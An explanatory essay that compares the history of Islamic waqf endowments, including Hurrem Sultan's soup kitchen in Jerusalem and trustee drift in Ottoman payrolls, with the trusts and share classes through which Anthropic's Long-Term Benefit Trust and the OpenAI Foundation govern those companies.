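# What the history of waqf endowments teaches about perpetual trusts that control AI labs

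## What is a waqf?

A waqf is an Islamic endowment. An owner permanently gives up a piece of property, specifies in a deed what its income will pay for, and leaves a trustee to carry out the deed under a judge's supervision. From the eighth century to the nineteenth, waqfs across the Islamic world paid for much of what governments provide today, including mosques, schools, hospitals, soup kitchens, bridges and street fountains. Two leading AI developers, Anthropic and OpenAI, have bodies above them (the Long-Term Benefit Trust and the OpenAI Foundation) whose task is to hold the company to a stated mission. Like waqf trustees, the people who run those bodies must serve, over a long time, a purpose that somebody else wrote down.

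"Waqf" is Arabic for "stopping". Once a founder makes property a waqf, nobody may sell it, mortgage it, give it away or inherit it. The Qur'an does not mention waqfs. Muslim tradition traces them to advice that Muhammad gave his companion Umar about some valuable land, which the historian Singer (2002), in *Constructing Ottoman Beneficence*, translates as "retain the thing itself and devote its fruits to pious purposes". The economist Kuran (2001), in *The Provision of Public Goods under Islamic Law*, is wary of such reports because many first appear in writing long after the events. He dates the earliest waqfs of the classical kind to about a century after the birth of Islam, and the beginnings of their legal form to around 755. By the middle of the ninth century, jurists were writing treatises on the subject.

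### The parts and the rules

The founder had to be a free adult of sound mind who owned the property outright, with no debts or claims against it. Women founded waqfs too, and in records from the fifteenth to the eighteenth century they make up between a tenth and a half of founders, depending on the place. Historians disagree about whether Jews and Christians could found waqfs. Singer writes that they could endow anything that Islamic law counted as a pious purpose, such as a fountain, while Kuran holds that before the nineteenth century the law ordinarily left them to set up similar institutions outside the Islamic courts.

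The property was normally immovable and earned an income, such as farmland, shops, mills or a bath house. Jurists made exceptions for a few movable things, including books, horses and weapons. The income went to beneficiaries, which could be an institution, a group of people or named individuals. The legal meaning of "pious purpose" was broad. Kuran's examples include waqfs that paid a neighbourhood's taxes, organised picnics for a guild and looked after storks.

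A founder could create a waqf by speaking a set formula before witnesses, but most founders wrote a deed, and in Ottoman times judges often copied its terms into their court registers. The deed named the trustee and specified who would take over when that trustee died. Trustees collected the income, maintained the property, paid the staff and carried out the founder's instructions. If the line of succession ran out, the local judge chose the next trustee. Judges also settled disputes and had to approve any major change to the property, though Kuran notes that they supervised charitable waqfs much more closely than family ones.

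A waqf was governed by three rules. The first was that it was perpetual, so its purpose had to outlast any particular beneficiary. Founders therefore named the poor, often those of Mecca and Medina, to receive the income if the family died out or the building fell down, on the assumption that there would always be poor people. Kahf (1999) points out in *Toward the Revival of Awqāf* that jurists of the Maliki school did allow a founder to set a time limit, except on a mosque.

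A waqf was also irrevocable, though jurists disagreed about this at first. Abu Hanifa, the eighth-century founder of the legal school that the Ottomans followed, thought a waqf was permanent only if the founder made it in a final testament. His student Abu Yusuf held that no founder could take a waqf back, and Ottoman courts sided with him. By custom, someone would formally ask the judge to annul a new waqf at its founding, and the judge would refuse, citing Abu Yusuf. The refusal was recorded, sometimes in the deed itself.

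The third rule, inalienability, is the "stopping" that the word waqf refers to. But a judge could permit an exchange of one property for another (istibdal), and some founders reserved wider powers of change in the deed.

### Charitable, family, mixed and cash waqfs

A charitable waqf served the public from the start, while a family waqf supported the founder's descendants first and the poor only after the descendants had died out. Jurists accepted this because they counted providing for one's kin as charity. The founder could serve as the first trustee, draw a salary and hire relatives. Trustees of family waqfs normally kept 10 to 15 percent of the income, and some deeds gave them whatever was left after the stated expenses. Kuran thinks most founders were mainly sheltering wealth from rulers.

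Most waqfs served both the founder's family and outsiders. Kuran cites Bahaeddin Yediyıldız's study of eighteenth-century Ottoman waqfs, which found that 18 percent were purely charitable, 7 percent did nothing for anyone outside the family, and the other 75 percent were family waqfs that also spent significant sums on outsiders. These percentages count foundations and are a poor guide to how the money was divided, because a few of the charitable waqfs, above all those of the sultans, were enormous. The share of family waqfs among new foundations also varied widely by place. It was 96 percent in Nablus between 1800 and 1860 and 43 percent in Aleppo between 1770 and 1840.

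In a cash waqf the founder endowed money. The trustee lent it out and spent the return on the founder's purpose, such as a schoolteacher's salary. This conflicted with two principles of Islamic law, that a waqf's property should be immovable and that loans should not bear interest. Ebu's-Su'ud, the chief religious official of the Ottoman Empire in the mid-sixteenth century, allowed it anyway, arguing that it was popular and served people's welfare. By then, according to Kuran, cash waqfs made up more than half of all new Ottoman waqfs, though most were small. They hardly spread to the empire's Arabic-speaking lands. The deed still bound the trustee of a cash waqf. One eighteenth-century founder, for example, required his trustees to lend at exactly 10 percent, and only to merchants in the town of Amasya.

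### Why a waqf was not a corporation

A corporation is a legal person. It owns property and goes to court in its own name, and the people who run it can usually rewrite its rules, change its business or merge it with another. Classical Islamic law had no such legal person, so when a waqf had a dispute, the trustee sued or was sued as an individual. Jurists also disagreed about who owned the property. Kahf sorts their views into three groups. One view, held by Malik and many others, left ownership with the founder and then with the founder's heirs, who could not sell the property.

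As a result, nobody inside a waqf had a general power to change it. Even the founder ordinarily could not alter its purpose once it existed. Kuran gives the example of a waqf that maintained an inn on a trade route, which the caravans stopped using two centuries later. Unless the founder had allowed it, the trustee could not spend the money on a port or on an inn somewhere else. He could wait until the purpose had plainly failed, and then the income went to the poor. Similarly, small waqfs that each maintained a stretch of road could not combine to do the work more cheaply unless their founders had provided for it, although some founders did direct their waqf's income to a larger one.

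Kahf, by contrast, calls the waqf an early version of the corporation. He means a fund that managers run for others' benefit, apart from both private business and the state, and in that sense the comparison is fair. But Kuran has the stronger case on legal personality and the power of self-amendment, the points that matter for a trustee facing changed circumstances. Twentieth-century reforms also support his view, because they gave many modern waqfs legal personality and a board with wide powers, which lawmakers would not have needed to add if the old form had included them.

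### One deed: a soup kitchen in Jerusalem

Hurrem Sultan, the wife of the Ottoman sultan Süleyman I, founded a public kitchen in Jerusalem in the 1550s. Its records are unusually full, and Singer used them to reconstruct the founding step by step.

Founders could endow only what belonged to them, so Süleyman first transferred the properties to Hurrem in ten title deeds between 1550 and 1557. Hurrem then made her waqf deed, which survives in a Turkish version of May 1552 and an Arabic one of June 1557. After long passages of praise for God and for the imperial couple, the deed appoints a supervisor and lists the buildings, the properties that would support them, and the staff with their duties and wages. It also includes recipes, the size of each person's portion, and rules for the accounts.

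Hurrem mostly gave tax revenue. The villages on the list went on farming as before, but dues that had gone to the state or its officers now went to the waqf. In the 1552 deed, the income came from the village of Amyun and from a market, soap factories, mills and an inn in and around Tripoli, in what is now Lebanon. This worked badly because Tripoli was about 300 kilometres away, the collectors needed an armed escort, and the soap factories kept breaking down. By the time of the 1557 deed, the two soap factories and the windmills had been removed and twenty villages in the districts of Jerusalem and Gaza had been added. Jericho headed the list in a summary title deed of June 1557 but was missing from the waqf deed of the same date. Hurrem also endowed a new public bath near the kitchen, which the trustee leased to an operator.

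The money supported a small mosque, fifty-five rooms, an inn for travellers and, above all, the kitchen. Cooks made rice soup in the morning and cracked-wheat soup in the evening, for about 500 people at each meal. Employees received a ladle of soup and two loaves of bread, and residents of the rooms received a ladle and one loaf. Each of the 400 "poor and needy" received one loaf and shared a ladle of soup with another person. The kitchen served meat on Friday evenings and in Ramadan. Hurrem forbade anyone to carry food away in buckets or to get a place at the table through special pleading.

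Her first deed provided for thirty-seven employees and her second for forty-nine. They included cooks, bakers, men to pound the wheat, dishwashers, a miller, a doorkeeper, a secretary and rent collectors, whose number rose from one to five as the number of villages grew. Over sixteen months in 1554 and 1555, food accounted for 39 percent of spending, building work (mostly on the bath) for 36 percent, and salaries for only 6 percent.

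Hurrem kept a share in the waqf's administration for her lifetime and gave its supervision to whoever held the office of chief white eunuch at the sultan's palace in Istanbul, rather than to her descendants. The eunuch received the waqf's accounts and surplus but no salary from it, and he probably chose the trustee who ran it locally. The judge in Jerusalem was responsible for checking that appointees were suitable and for ruling on disputes. Five men served as trustee in roughly the first decade, all mid-career officers who already lived on revenue grants from the state. Haydar repaired the buildings, mostly before the deed of 1552. Ali followed for about a year and a half, then Ferhad from the summer of 1554. Bayram, a wealthy local man who had lent the waqf his own money, took over in the winter of 1555–56. Turgud replaced him for a few months, and again in 1558.

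The deed was a less exact guide to the kitchen's work than its recipes suggest. The kitchen was already serving food in the autumn of 1551, before either version of the deed existed. Until Ferhad's time it served one meal a day instead of the two Hurrem had ordered, and then far more than 400 poor people came. Singer concludes that a founder's deed gave only a general outline, which trustees had to fill in and adjust as circumstances changed.

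Kuran draws the opposite lesson from the same foundation. He reports that in 1789 its trustee refused to hire a money changer, though some employees wanted one, because Hurrem had made no provision for new posts. The example is doubtful because Singer's list of the staff in the 1557 deed includes a cashier or money changer, so the trustee may have been relying on the older deed or had some other reason to refuse. Cooks were still preparing meals for the poor in the foundation's kitchen in March 2025, according to Daily Sabah's *Hurrem Sultan’s Ottoman legacy still serves vulnerable in Jerusalem* (2025).

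### How much property waqfs held

No one kept a running total of waqf property, and the estimates below come from different dates and measure different things. The early figure for Egypt is from *Waqfization in the late Mamluk Empire*, and Kuran collected the others from earlier scholars.

| Place and date | Estimated share under waqf |
|---|---|
| Egypt, early 1500s | 10/24 of cultivable land |
| Ottoman Empire, late 1700s | about a third of productive land |
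| Greece, 1829 | about a third of the country's area |
| Algeria, mid-1800s | half of farmland |
| Tunisia, 1883 | a third of farmland |
| Turkey, 1923 | three-quarters of arable land |
| Egypt, about 1923 | an eighth of cultivated land |
| Iran, about 1923 | a seventh of cultivated land |

The figure for the whole Ottoman Empire is inferred from income. Yediyıldız estimated that some 20,000 waqfs had a combined income equal to a third of the state's revenue, and Kuran converted this to land by assuming that farmers on waqf land paid at the same rate as farmers on state land. He concedes that the estimates in general rest on "debatable assumptions", but he sees no dispute about the orders of magnitude. The Turkish figure deserves the most caution because it is so far above the others.

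Kuran also reasons that waqfs must have held less in earlier centuries, because property given to them tended to stay with them. But the two Egyptian figures suggest that endowed land there shrank from over two-fifths to an eighth in four hundred years, and the Ottomans, who conquered Egypt in 1517, claimed much of it. There are no comparable estimates for buildings and other urban property, although surviving deeds show that some waqfs held many houses, shops and workshops.

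These shares measure the property that waqfs held, not how much they gave to charity. Adıgüzel and Kuran (2024) observe in *Keeping while Giving* that private philanthropy in premodern Western Europe never exceeded one percent of private wealth. Waqfs controlled far more than that, but only part of their income paid for social services, and the rest went to trustees, staff and families. The public share could still be large. By the end of the eighteenth century, waqf kitchens in Istanbul, a city of perhaps 700,000, fed up to 30,000 people a day.

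### The common-law trust

The trust is the closest counterpart to the waqf in English-speaking countries. A founder gives property to a trustee, who becomes its legal owner but must use it only for the people or purpose the founder chose, and courts enforce that duty. A trust for particular people usually has to end eventually, but a charitable trust, which serves a purpose the law recognises as charity, can last forever. A public official, in England the Attorney General, can go to court to protect it. A purpose trust also serves a purpose without named beneficiaries, but the purpose need not be charitable. Common-law judges were traditionally reluctant to enforce non-charitable purpose trusts, but some American states now permit them by statute.

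Waqfs resemble trusts closely enough that historians have wondered whether Europeans borrowed the idea. Trusts appeared in Western Europe only in the thirteenth century, some five hundred years after waqfs, and the legal scholar Monica Gaudiosi judged that the 1264 statutes of Merton College, Oxford, would pass for a waqf deed if they were in Arabic. The main differences are in ownership, duration and trustees' discretion. A common-law trustee is the legal owner of the property, whereas a waqf trustee only administered it. English judges were resisting perpetual family settlements as early as the fourteenth century, while a family waqf could tie up an estate for as long as there were descendants. Kuran argues that Western founders gradually gave trustees more discretion, eventually letting them run a business or hold a majority of a company's voting shares. Waqf trustees gained comparable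 legal freedom only in the twentieth century.

Historians of the waqf disagree most about how much the duty to follow the founder's instructions mattered. Kuran holds that it made waqfs rigid, and that this rigidity helped to hold back the economies of the Middle East. Haim Gerber and Miriam Hoexter, who worked from court and waqf records, stress how well waqfs could adapt. Hoexter showed that the trustees of a waqf in Algiers enlarged its endowment between the seventeenth and nineteenth centuries by buying, selling and exchanging property, and Gerber found a Palestinian jurist who was willing to let a deserted mosque's endowment go to another mosque. Kuran accepts these cases, but replies that the archives would hold no trace of changes that trustees never attempted because the law made them too costly or too risky.

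## How do trusts and foundations control AI labs?

In an ordinary company, stockholders elect the directors, who appoint a chief executive to run the business. Anthropic's trust and OpenAI's foundation each hold special stock that lets them choose directors, on the theory that these directors will keep to the company's mission when investors would prefer something else.

Both companies are also public benefit corporations, for-profit companies whose directors must balance stockholders' financial interests, the interests of people the company materially affects, and a stated public benefit. Anthropic's *Form S-1* (2026), the registration document an American company files before selling shares to the public, defines its benefit as the responsible development of advanced AI for humanity's long-term good. According to 凤凰网's *Anthropic上市在即* (2026), a Chinese account of reporting by TechCrunch,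 this legal form protects directors from lawsuits by angry investors when they put safety ahead of stockholder value. But it does not require them to put safety first, and it does not specify who chooses them.

### Anthropic's five classes of stock

Anthropic filed its S-1 on 26 October 2026 and listed its shares on the Nasdaq on 19 November. *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026) reported that the company expected to keep about $117 billion from the offering and a private sale alongside it. The offering divided power in a new way across five classes of stock.

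| Class | Who holds it | Votes | Economic rights |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Public investors and the co-founders, among others | One per share | Yes |
| N | Mainly business partners, including Amazon and Google | None, except where the law requires them | Yes |
| E | Employees other than the co-founders | Certain limited matters | None |
| F (one share) | Founder LLC, a company that seven co-founders own | 50.1 percent of the vote on general matters | None |
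| T (one share) | The Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT) | Elects and removes most of the board | None |

Anthropic's board has seven seats. The trust elects four directors with its Class T share, and the holders of Class F and Class A stock elect the other three, according to Ya Libnan's *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’* (2026), a repost of a Reuters story on the draft filing. The co-founders' Class F stock carries 50.1 percent of the vote for those three seats, so when most co-founders agree, they can choose all three directors over the objections of public investors. *As Anthropic Goes Public* (Stokel-Walker, 2026), published on the day of the listing, also reports that the co-founders have 50.1 percent of general votes and that the trust controls a majority of the board.

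Popular AI (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude*, warns against adding these two percentages together. The trust has no vote on matters that go to stockholders generally, such as shareholder proposals, and the co-founders' share has no vote on the trust's four directors.

Stock with unequal votes is common. In 2025, 41 percent of companies that went public in the United States had more than one class of stock, according to figures from the finance professor Jay Ritter cited in *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026). Anthropic's version is unusual in how far it separates votes from ownership. Each of the seven co-founders owns about 240 million Class A shares. Together they own roughly a tenth of the company, judging by the 846.8 million Class N shares, about 5 percent of the company, that Anthropic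 put into a Public Benefit Fund. Each co-founder has pledged to give away 80 percent of their stake, and could give away 98 percent and keep an equal say in the Class F vote.

Similarly, a waqf founder who named himself the first trustee gave up the property but went on managing it. The Public Benefit Fund is Anthropic's closest equivalent to a waqf endowment because its stock is worth about $70 billion at the offer price of $83 a share, while the trust's own share has no claim on profits.

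### When the co-founders' control ends

Popular AI lists the members of Founder LLC: Dario Amodei, his sister Daniela Amodei, Jack Clark, Tom Brown, Sam McCandlish, Jared Kaplan and Christopher Olah. Dina (2026) reported in *Ben Mann is missing from the seven founders who will control Anthropic* that Ben Mann is not a member. Anthropic says it is still fair to call him a co-founder.

A majority of the members decides how to vote the Class F share. If no majority forms, its votes divide in the same proportions as those of the Class A stockholders, so a split among the co-founders leaves the decision to public stockholders. Anthropic cannot dilute the 50.1 percent by issuing more stock. Members lose their place if they leave the company, die or sell too many shares, and can also lose it for "cause". The share disappears once Founder LLC has had fewer than three of the seven members for 90 days.

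In the Reuters story on the draft filing, the share instead starts to lapse when two or fewer "co-founders or their successors" remain. If departing members can hand their places to successors, the co-founders' bloc could continue for generations, much as a family waqf did. Under Lichtenberg's version, it ends within the co-founders' lifetimes.

*Who controls powerful AI?*, a Reuters story published by KSL, reports that once Class F is gone, the board divides into three groups of similar size, each serving three-year terms. Companies once used such staggered boards to fend off hostile takeovers, because a buyer could replace only about a third of the directors in any one year. The trust would keep its power to choose the majority, and no other holder would have a block of votes comparable to the co-founders'.

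Dario Amodei, the chief executive, also controls the votes of some shares that belong to charities. *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026) reports that two of the 33 exhibits to the S-1 are irrevocable proxies giving him those votes. Donating stock to charity therefore does not necessarily spread voting power more widely.

### The trustees and what they can do

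The LTBT is a purpose trust under Delaware law. Its lawyers described its design in *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023), on the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance. At first the trust elected one of Anthropic's five directors. That number was to grow to two and then three as time passed or as Anthropic raised more money. The trust now holds a majority, with four of seven seats.

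The trust has five seats. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), an analysis on the forum LessWrong, quotes an Anthropic statement that trustees serve one-year terms and elect new trustees. They consult the company on these elections, as Anthropic (2026) explained when it announced an appointment in January. In October 2026 the trust had four members, chaired by Neil "Buddy" Shah, the head of a global health charity. The trustees hold no Anthropic equity, and Anthropic describes them as independent of management and investors.

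This is a weaker form of succession than most waqf deeds provided, because no outside authority like the waqf's judge takes part in the choice. The short term also gives a majority of trustees regular chances to drop a colleague who disagrees with them.

The trustees' main power is to elect and remove directors. They also receive advance notice of certain major actions, which gives them time to speak to their directors or replace them. Under the certificate of incorporation that applied before the offering, loops found, these actions included the transfer of a sufficiently capable AI model and the transfer of a majority of the company's shares.

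Anthropic's trust can stop company decisions only indirectly, although Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), a German version of a Wall Street Journal article, describes it as able to stop them. Popular AI notes that Anthropic's S-1 expressly denies the trustees any authority over daily management or strategy. To prevent the release of a model, the trustees would have to persuade a majority of the board, or replace enough of the directors they appoint to get one. The new directors would still owe their duties to the company and would have to use their own judgement.

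Waqf trustees worked much closer to the endowed activity than Anthropic's trustees do to the company. Hurrem Sultan's trustees in Jerusalem leased out the bath and ran the kitchen themselves, while Anthropic's trustees choose some of the directors who supervise its executives. Whether Anthropic's trustees can act in time therefore depends on how much their directors tell them and how quickly they can find replacements. In October 2026, one of the trust's four board seats had been empty since May, which suggests replacement can be slow.

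According to the lawyers' 2023 account, the company and groups of stockholders who had owned a large enough stake for long enough could enforce the trust against its trustees. Both would be odd guardians of the mission, since the trust exists to restrain the company and resist pressure from stockholders. Because the LTBT is not a charity, no attorney general has a standing duty to protect it, as one would for a charitable trust.

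### Who can override or abolish the trust

Anthropic has never presented its trust as irrevocable. *The Long-Term Benefit Trust*, the company's 2023 announcement, described two ways to change the trust. Most changes needed the agreement of the trustees and either the board or the other stockholders. But a supermajority of stockholders could change the trust without the trustees' consent, and the required majority would rise as the trust gained more board seats. Anthropic called the trust an experiment and wanted a way out if it failed.

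*Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, an essay from 2024, mainly criticized Anthropic for not publishing the thresholds. It argued that if stockholders could overrule or abolish the trust on unknown terms, Anthropic had not shown that the trust could do anything stockholders disliked. The criticism was reasonable at the time. A June 2026 article comparing the two labs still described a supermajority of Anthropic's investors as able to end the arrangement (Fortune, 2026).

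On 7 October 2026, loops searched Anthropic's certificate of incorporation for the source of that power and did not find it. The certificate required both the trust's consent and supermajorities of several classes of stockholders to convert Class T stock into ordinary stock. Any power to dismantle the trust against the trustees' will therefore had to be in the trust agreement, which was then secret. A separate voting agreement, also secret, might have restricted the trust's choice of directors.

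At least the main document became public on 26 October. Rijo's inventory of the exhibits lists "the trust and founder agreements" as numbers 99.1 and 99.2, so anyone can now read the terms that govern the trust. The inventory includes a stockholders' agreement and an investors' rights agreement, but no document called "voting agreement". Publication puts the LTBT in the same position as the many waqfs whose deeds judges copied into court registers.

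The trust's power has no expiry date, but it can still change. Reuters reported that the S-1 allows for the Class T stock to be eliminated or transferred to a holder not bound by Anthropic's mission. After such a transfer, Anthropic's directors would still have to follow the public benefit provisions. Anthropic's stated reason for allowing these changes is to "preserve long-term flexibility if circumstances change". Ottoman courts were stricter with waqfs, whose property normally left the endowment only through a judge-approved exchange.

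The 2023 thresholds are a poor guide now because the offering changed who the voting stockholders are. If a general vote of stockholders could still amend the trust without the trustees, and doing so took three-quarters of all votes, outside investors could not do so alone, since all Class A stock together has 49.9 percent. The co-founders would start with 50.1 percent and need another 24.9, or half of the Class A votes. At a threshold of 85 percent, they would need about 70 percent of the Class A votes. A rule that required separate majorities in each class, like the old rule on converting Class T, would instead give every class a veto. These thresholds are illustrations. In 2024 the worry was that investors would abolish the trust. If general votes still count, investors can now do so only with the co-founders' help.

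### Can the co-founders and employees overrule the trust?

The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) concluded in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that the co-founders will largely run Anthropic indefinitely, and that "with the employees they can overrule" the trust. In his view, the trust would take over only after enough of the co-founders had left.

One rule in the S-1 supports this reading. According to 凤凰网, one of the trust's four directors is a "designated" director. When the trust chooses that director, or removes them without alleging misconduct, the nominating committee of Anthropic's board can refuse approval and send the decision to an employee vote. Rijo reports that employees lose their Class E stock if they join a rival, and that the co-founders receive none.

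The check applies to only one of the seven seats, but that seat decides the majority. The trust can fill three seats without anyone's permission, and the co-founders can fill three more if they agree among themselves. The seventh seat belongs to the designated director, and the trust needs either the committee's approval or the employees' support to appoint someone new to it. So Mowshowitz is right on the most important point, which is that the trust cannot be sure of a board majority if the co-founders and the employees act together.

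At most, this rule lets the co-founders and employees together deny the trust its majority, so "overrule" is still too strong a word. The employees vote only if the nominating committee refers the matter to them, and the committee may approve the trust's choice. The rule does not apply to the other three trust directors, whom the trust can replace at will, or when the trust removes the designated director for misconduct. Blocking the trust's candidate also does not by itself install the co-founders' choice.

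Reuters reported that Anthropic put Daniela Amodei, its president and co-founder and one of the seven members of Founder LLC, on the committee that decides whether a dispute with the trust goes to the employees. Anthropic could do this because the trust's hold over the board makes it a "controlled company" under Nasdaq rules, which exempts it from the usual requirement that independent directors handle nominations.

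The employees are not neutral either, because they work for the executives whose oversight is in dispute. In November 2023, OpenAI's staff sided with the chief executive against the board that had dismissed him. Anthropic's employees might behave differently, since many presumably joined for the company's mission, and a rule that gives them the last word could protect that mission from a trust that had strayed from it. In either case, the result would depend on the views of the current staff rather than on a text fixed in advance.

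An empty trust seat could change the outcome of a board vote. Before the offering, the certificate let the chief executive break ties on the board if he was a director and had no conflict of interest. In October 2026, with one trust seat empty, the board had three trust directors and three others. If the tie-breaking rule survived the offering, leaving the designated seat empty during a dispute would give Dario Amodei, the chief executive, the deciding vote. The trustees can avoid this by keeping all four seats full and agreeing on a designated director before a conflict begins.

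### OpenAI's recapitalization

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit, and in 2019 it set up a for-profit subsidiary under the nonprofit's control. The subsidiary capped the returns investors could earn, and anything above the cap was to go to the nonprofit.

On 28 October 2025 OpenAI completed a recapitalization that replaced these claims with ordinary stock. The subsidiary became OpenAI Group PBC, a public benefit corporation with no cap on returns, and the nonprofit took the name OpenAI Foundation. The Foundation received about 26 percent of the company, a stake that OpenAI then valued at roughly $130 billion. It also received a warrant that entitles it to additional shares if the share price rises more than tenfold over fifteen years. Microsoft received about 27 percent, and employees and other investors held the rest.

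This resembles an exchange of endowed property (istibdal) in Islamic law. The nonprofit gave up its claim to all profits above the cap and took a fixed fraction of the whole company. A judge had to permit such an exchange for a waqf, while OpenAI had to satisfy the attorneys general of California and Delaware. Whether the Foundation got a fair price depends on how likely the company was to exceed the old cap. The larger one expects OpenAI's eventual profits to be, the worse the exchange looks, and the warrant makes up only part of the difference.

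The OpenAI Foundation controls the company through a class of stock called Class N, which is unrelated to Anthropic's non-voting class of the same name. Bracy and Aguilar (2026) explain in *We got California to intervene about OpenAI's corporate switch from nonprofit status* that this stock gives the Foundation almost complete control over who sits on the company's board, and sole authority over "safety and security decisions". Both belong to EyesOnOpenAI, a coalition that has campaigned against the restructuring, but they describe the Foundation's legal powers as extensive.

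Bracy and Aguilar criticize how those powers may work in practice. OpenAI's articles of incorporation do not define a "safety and security" decision. The Foundation can also sell its 26 percent stake at any time and still appoint the board. Bracy and Aguilar present this as a risk for future investors, because the controlling body must put the mission ahead of the share price and might have no money at stake. This arrangement is partly good for the mission, because trustees without a stake have less reason to favour the share price. Anthropic excludes its trustees from ownership for this reason. But if the Foundation sold its whole stake, its endowment would be in cash and it would have only governance rights over the company, as the LTBT does now.

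### The terms with the attorneys general

US state attorneys general protect charitable assets on the public's behalf. OpenAI's nonprofit was a Delaware corporation with its headquarters in California, so both states had jurisdiction. The California attorney general, Rob Bonta, signed a memorandum of understanding with OpenAI dated 27 October 2025, and the Delaware attorney general, Kathy Jennings, issued a statement that she did not object. Both gave conditional consent, and their main conditions overlap.

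First, the Foundation can appoint and remove the directors of OpenAI Group. Second, on safety and security matters those directors must consider only the mission and may not weigh stockholders' financial interests. This is stricter than the ordinary duty of a public benefit corporation's directors, who must balance the two. But it applies only to decisions classed as safety or security matters, so the missing definition that Bracy and Aguilar criticize is a serious gap. If the company treats the timing of a release as a commercial matter, its directors can still weigh stockholders' interests against the mission.

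The Foundation also has a Safety and Security Committee, which can review the company's safety practices and require changes, including halting the release of a model. Anthropic's trustees have less direct power, because they can only choose directors and advise.

The weakness of the OpenAI arrangement is that the Foundation's directors mostly supervise themselves. When the recapitalization took effect, nearly all of them were also directors of OpenAI Group. The attorneys general required the committee's chair to stay off the company's board, although the chair may attend its meetings as an observer. They also gave the Foundation a year to have at least two directors, including the chair, who were not also on the company's board. Even after that change, most of the Foundation's directors may be reviewing decisions they made as directors of the company. Anthropic's trustees are much more separate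 from the company, but they have less direct power over what it does.

The other conditions give the attorneys general a continuing role, since OpenAI must notify them before making significant changes to its governance. OpenAI also promised California that it would remain in the state and take measures to reduce the risks of its products to teenagers. According to Bracy and Aguilar, Bonta's approval also depended on the Foundation continuing to operate as a genuine nonprofit under California charitable trust law, and his office has confirmed that it is investigating the company.

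The parties can renegotiate these terms. One commentator told Fortune that if OpenAI's structure made it hard to sell shares to the public at a reasonable valuation, it would not be surprising if the company asked the attorneys general to modify the October 2025 terms. This gives OpenAI's arrangement a different weak point from Anthropic's. Employees and co-founders can obstruct the LTBT from inside the company, and the thresholds for changing it are a private matter between the company, its stockholders and the trustees. The Foundation's safeguards can weaken if the two attorneys general agree, or if their successors lose interest. But the attorneys general answer to voters and have no stake in the share price, and OpenAI cannot release itself from its promises without their agreement.

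### The parts of a waqf and their counterparts

Neither Anthropic's structure nor OpenAI's matches a waqf exactly. A waqf's founder was normally a person who gave up something valuable and eventually died. Anthropic, by contrast, created the trust meant to supervise it, and the company and its co-founders can still bargain with the trustees. OpenAI's nonprofit existed before the company it now controls, so it is more like an old endowment that has exchanged its property than a new one.

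The property differs even more. Hurrem's villages and bath produced income that paid for soup, and a trustee who neglected them would soon have run out of money. The Class T share produces no income and matters only when the trustees use its votes. The OpenAI Foundation holds both kinds of property: stock it can sell to pay for charitable work, and stock whose only use is control.

| | Waqf | Long-Term Benefit Trust | OpenAI Foundation |
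|---|---|---|---|
| Founder | An individual owner | Anthropic | OpenAI's original founders, in 2015; the present form dates from 2025 |
| Deed | The waqf deed, often copied into a court register | The trust agreement, public since October 2026, and Anthropic's certificate of incorporation | The corporate charters of the Foundation and OpenAI Group, and the terms with the two attorneys general |
| Property | Land, buildings or money that earned an income | One Class T share, with votes for most of the board and no economic rights | Class N stock that controls the board, and about 26 percent of the company |
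| Trustee | A person the deed named, with a line of successors | Up to five people on one-year terms, who elect their own successors | The Foundation's board, most of whose members also sat on the company's board in 2025 |
| Supervisor | The judge | No public official; in the 2023 account, the company and some large stockholders could enforce the trust | The attorneys general of California and Delaware |
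| Beneficiary | The people or institutions the founder chose, and finally the poor | Humanity, as a purpose, with no named beneficiary | Humanity, as a charitable purpose |
| Amendment rule | None, unless the founder reserved a power; a judge could permit an exchange of property | The trust agreement governs; in 2023, trustees with the board or stockholders, or a large stockholder supermajority alone. Employees can block changes to one board seat if the nominating committee asks them | The Foundation and company, after notice to the attorneys general, who must agree to any change in their terms |

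## How did trustees drift from the founder's purpose?

Trustees could drift from the founder's purpose gradually, without stealing anything, and the drift usually began with succession. The founder's rule might pass the post to a son or daughter, the holder of some office, or whoever the judge preferred. The early trustees had known the founder, but a trustee a hundred years later had got the post through a parent, a patron or an official, and saw it mainly as a source of income. A trustee who did not want the work could keep the pay and leave the duties to a deputy. Money left over at the end of the year tended to go on salaries. When the deed did not cover a question, the trustee had to guess what the founder would have wanted, and over time many reasonable guesses could take a waqf far from its original purpose.

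Economists would call the founder a principal and the trustee an agent, and a dead founder could not supervise the trustee. Kuran thinks this is why founders and rulers accepted such strict rules, which protected beneficiaries from embezzlement and mismanagement and did little harm while the economy changed slowly. But deeds decayed, went missing or were tampered with, and a court could then alter a waqf's organisation or even its mission. Judges also disagreed about whether to follow a founder's literal words or intention. A trustee who read the deed creatively could, over the years, make changes the founder would never have authorised.

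The way trustees were paid could also lead them away from the founder's purpose. Suppose a waqf earns 1,000 coins a year and must feed the poor, but the deed does not say how much to spend on food. A trustee who takes 10 percent of the income earns 100 coins however much he spends on food, while one who keeps whatever remains after expenses earns an extra coin for every coin he saves on food. Kuran notes that paying trustees out of the remainder, as some family waqfs did, encouraged them to interpret their charitable duties narrowly.

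### Three payrolls in Istanbul

The clearest figures on drift come from three of the largest Ottoman waqfs, which supported the mosque complexes of the sultans Mehmed II, Selim I and Süleyman I in Istanbul. *Aspects of Employment in Ottoman Waqfs* (Karademir, 2024) studies a pay register dated 4 February 1702, which officials drew up to audit the staff. The officials sorted the payments by whether the founder's deed had provided for them. The amounts below are in akçe (a silver coin) per day.

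| | Mehmed II | Selim I | Süleyman I |
|---|---|---|---|
| Posts in the founder's deed | 1,867 | 1,429 | 3,071 |
| Added posts that a judge approved in 1663 | 474 | – | 887.5 |
| Meat allowance and similar payments | 1,059 | 433 | 842 |
| Other added posts, recorded in 1702 | 549 | 2,905 | 2,084.5 |
| Total | 3,949 | 4,767 | 6,885 |
| Share for posts in the deed | 47% | 30% | 45% |

These percentages exaggerate the drift somewhat, because Mehmed's deed granted his staff and students about 308 kilograms of meat. Counting the meat allowances as part of the founders' instructions raises the shares to 74, 39 and 57 percent, but more than two-fifths of the combined payroll still went to posts that no founder had created.

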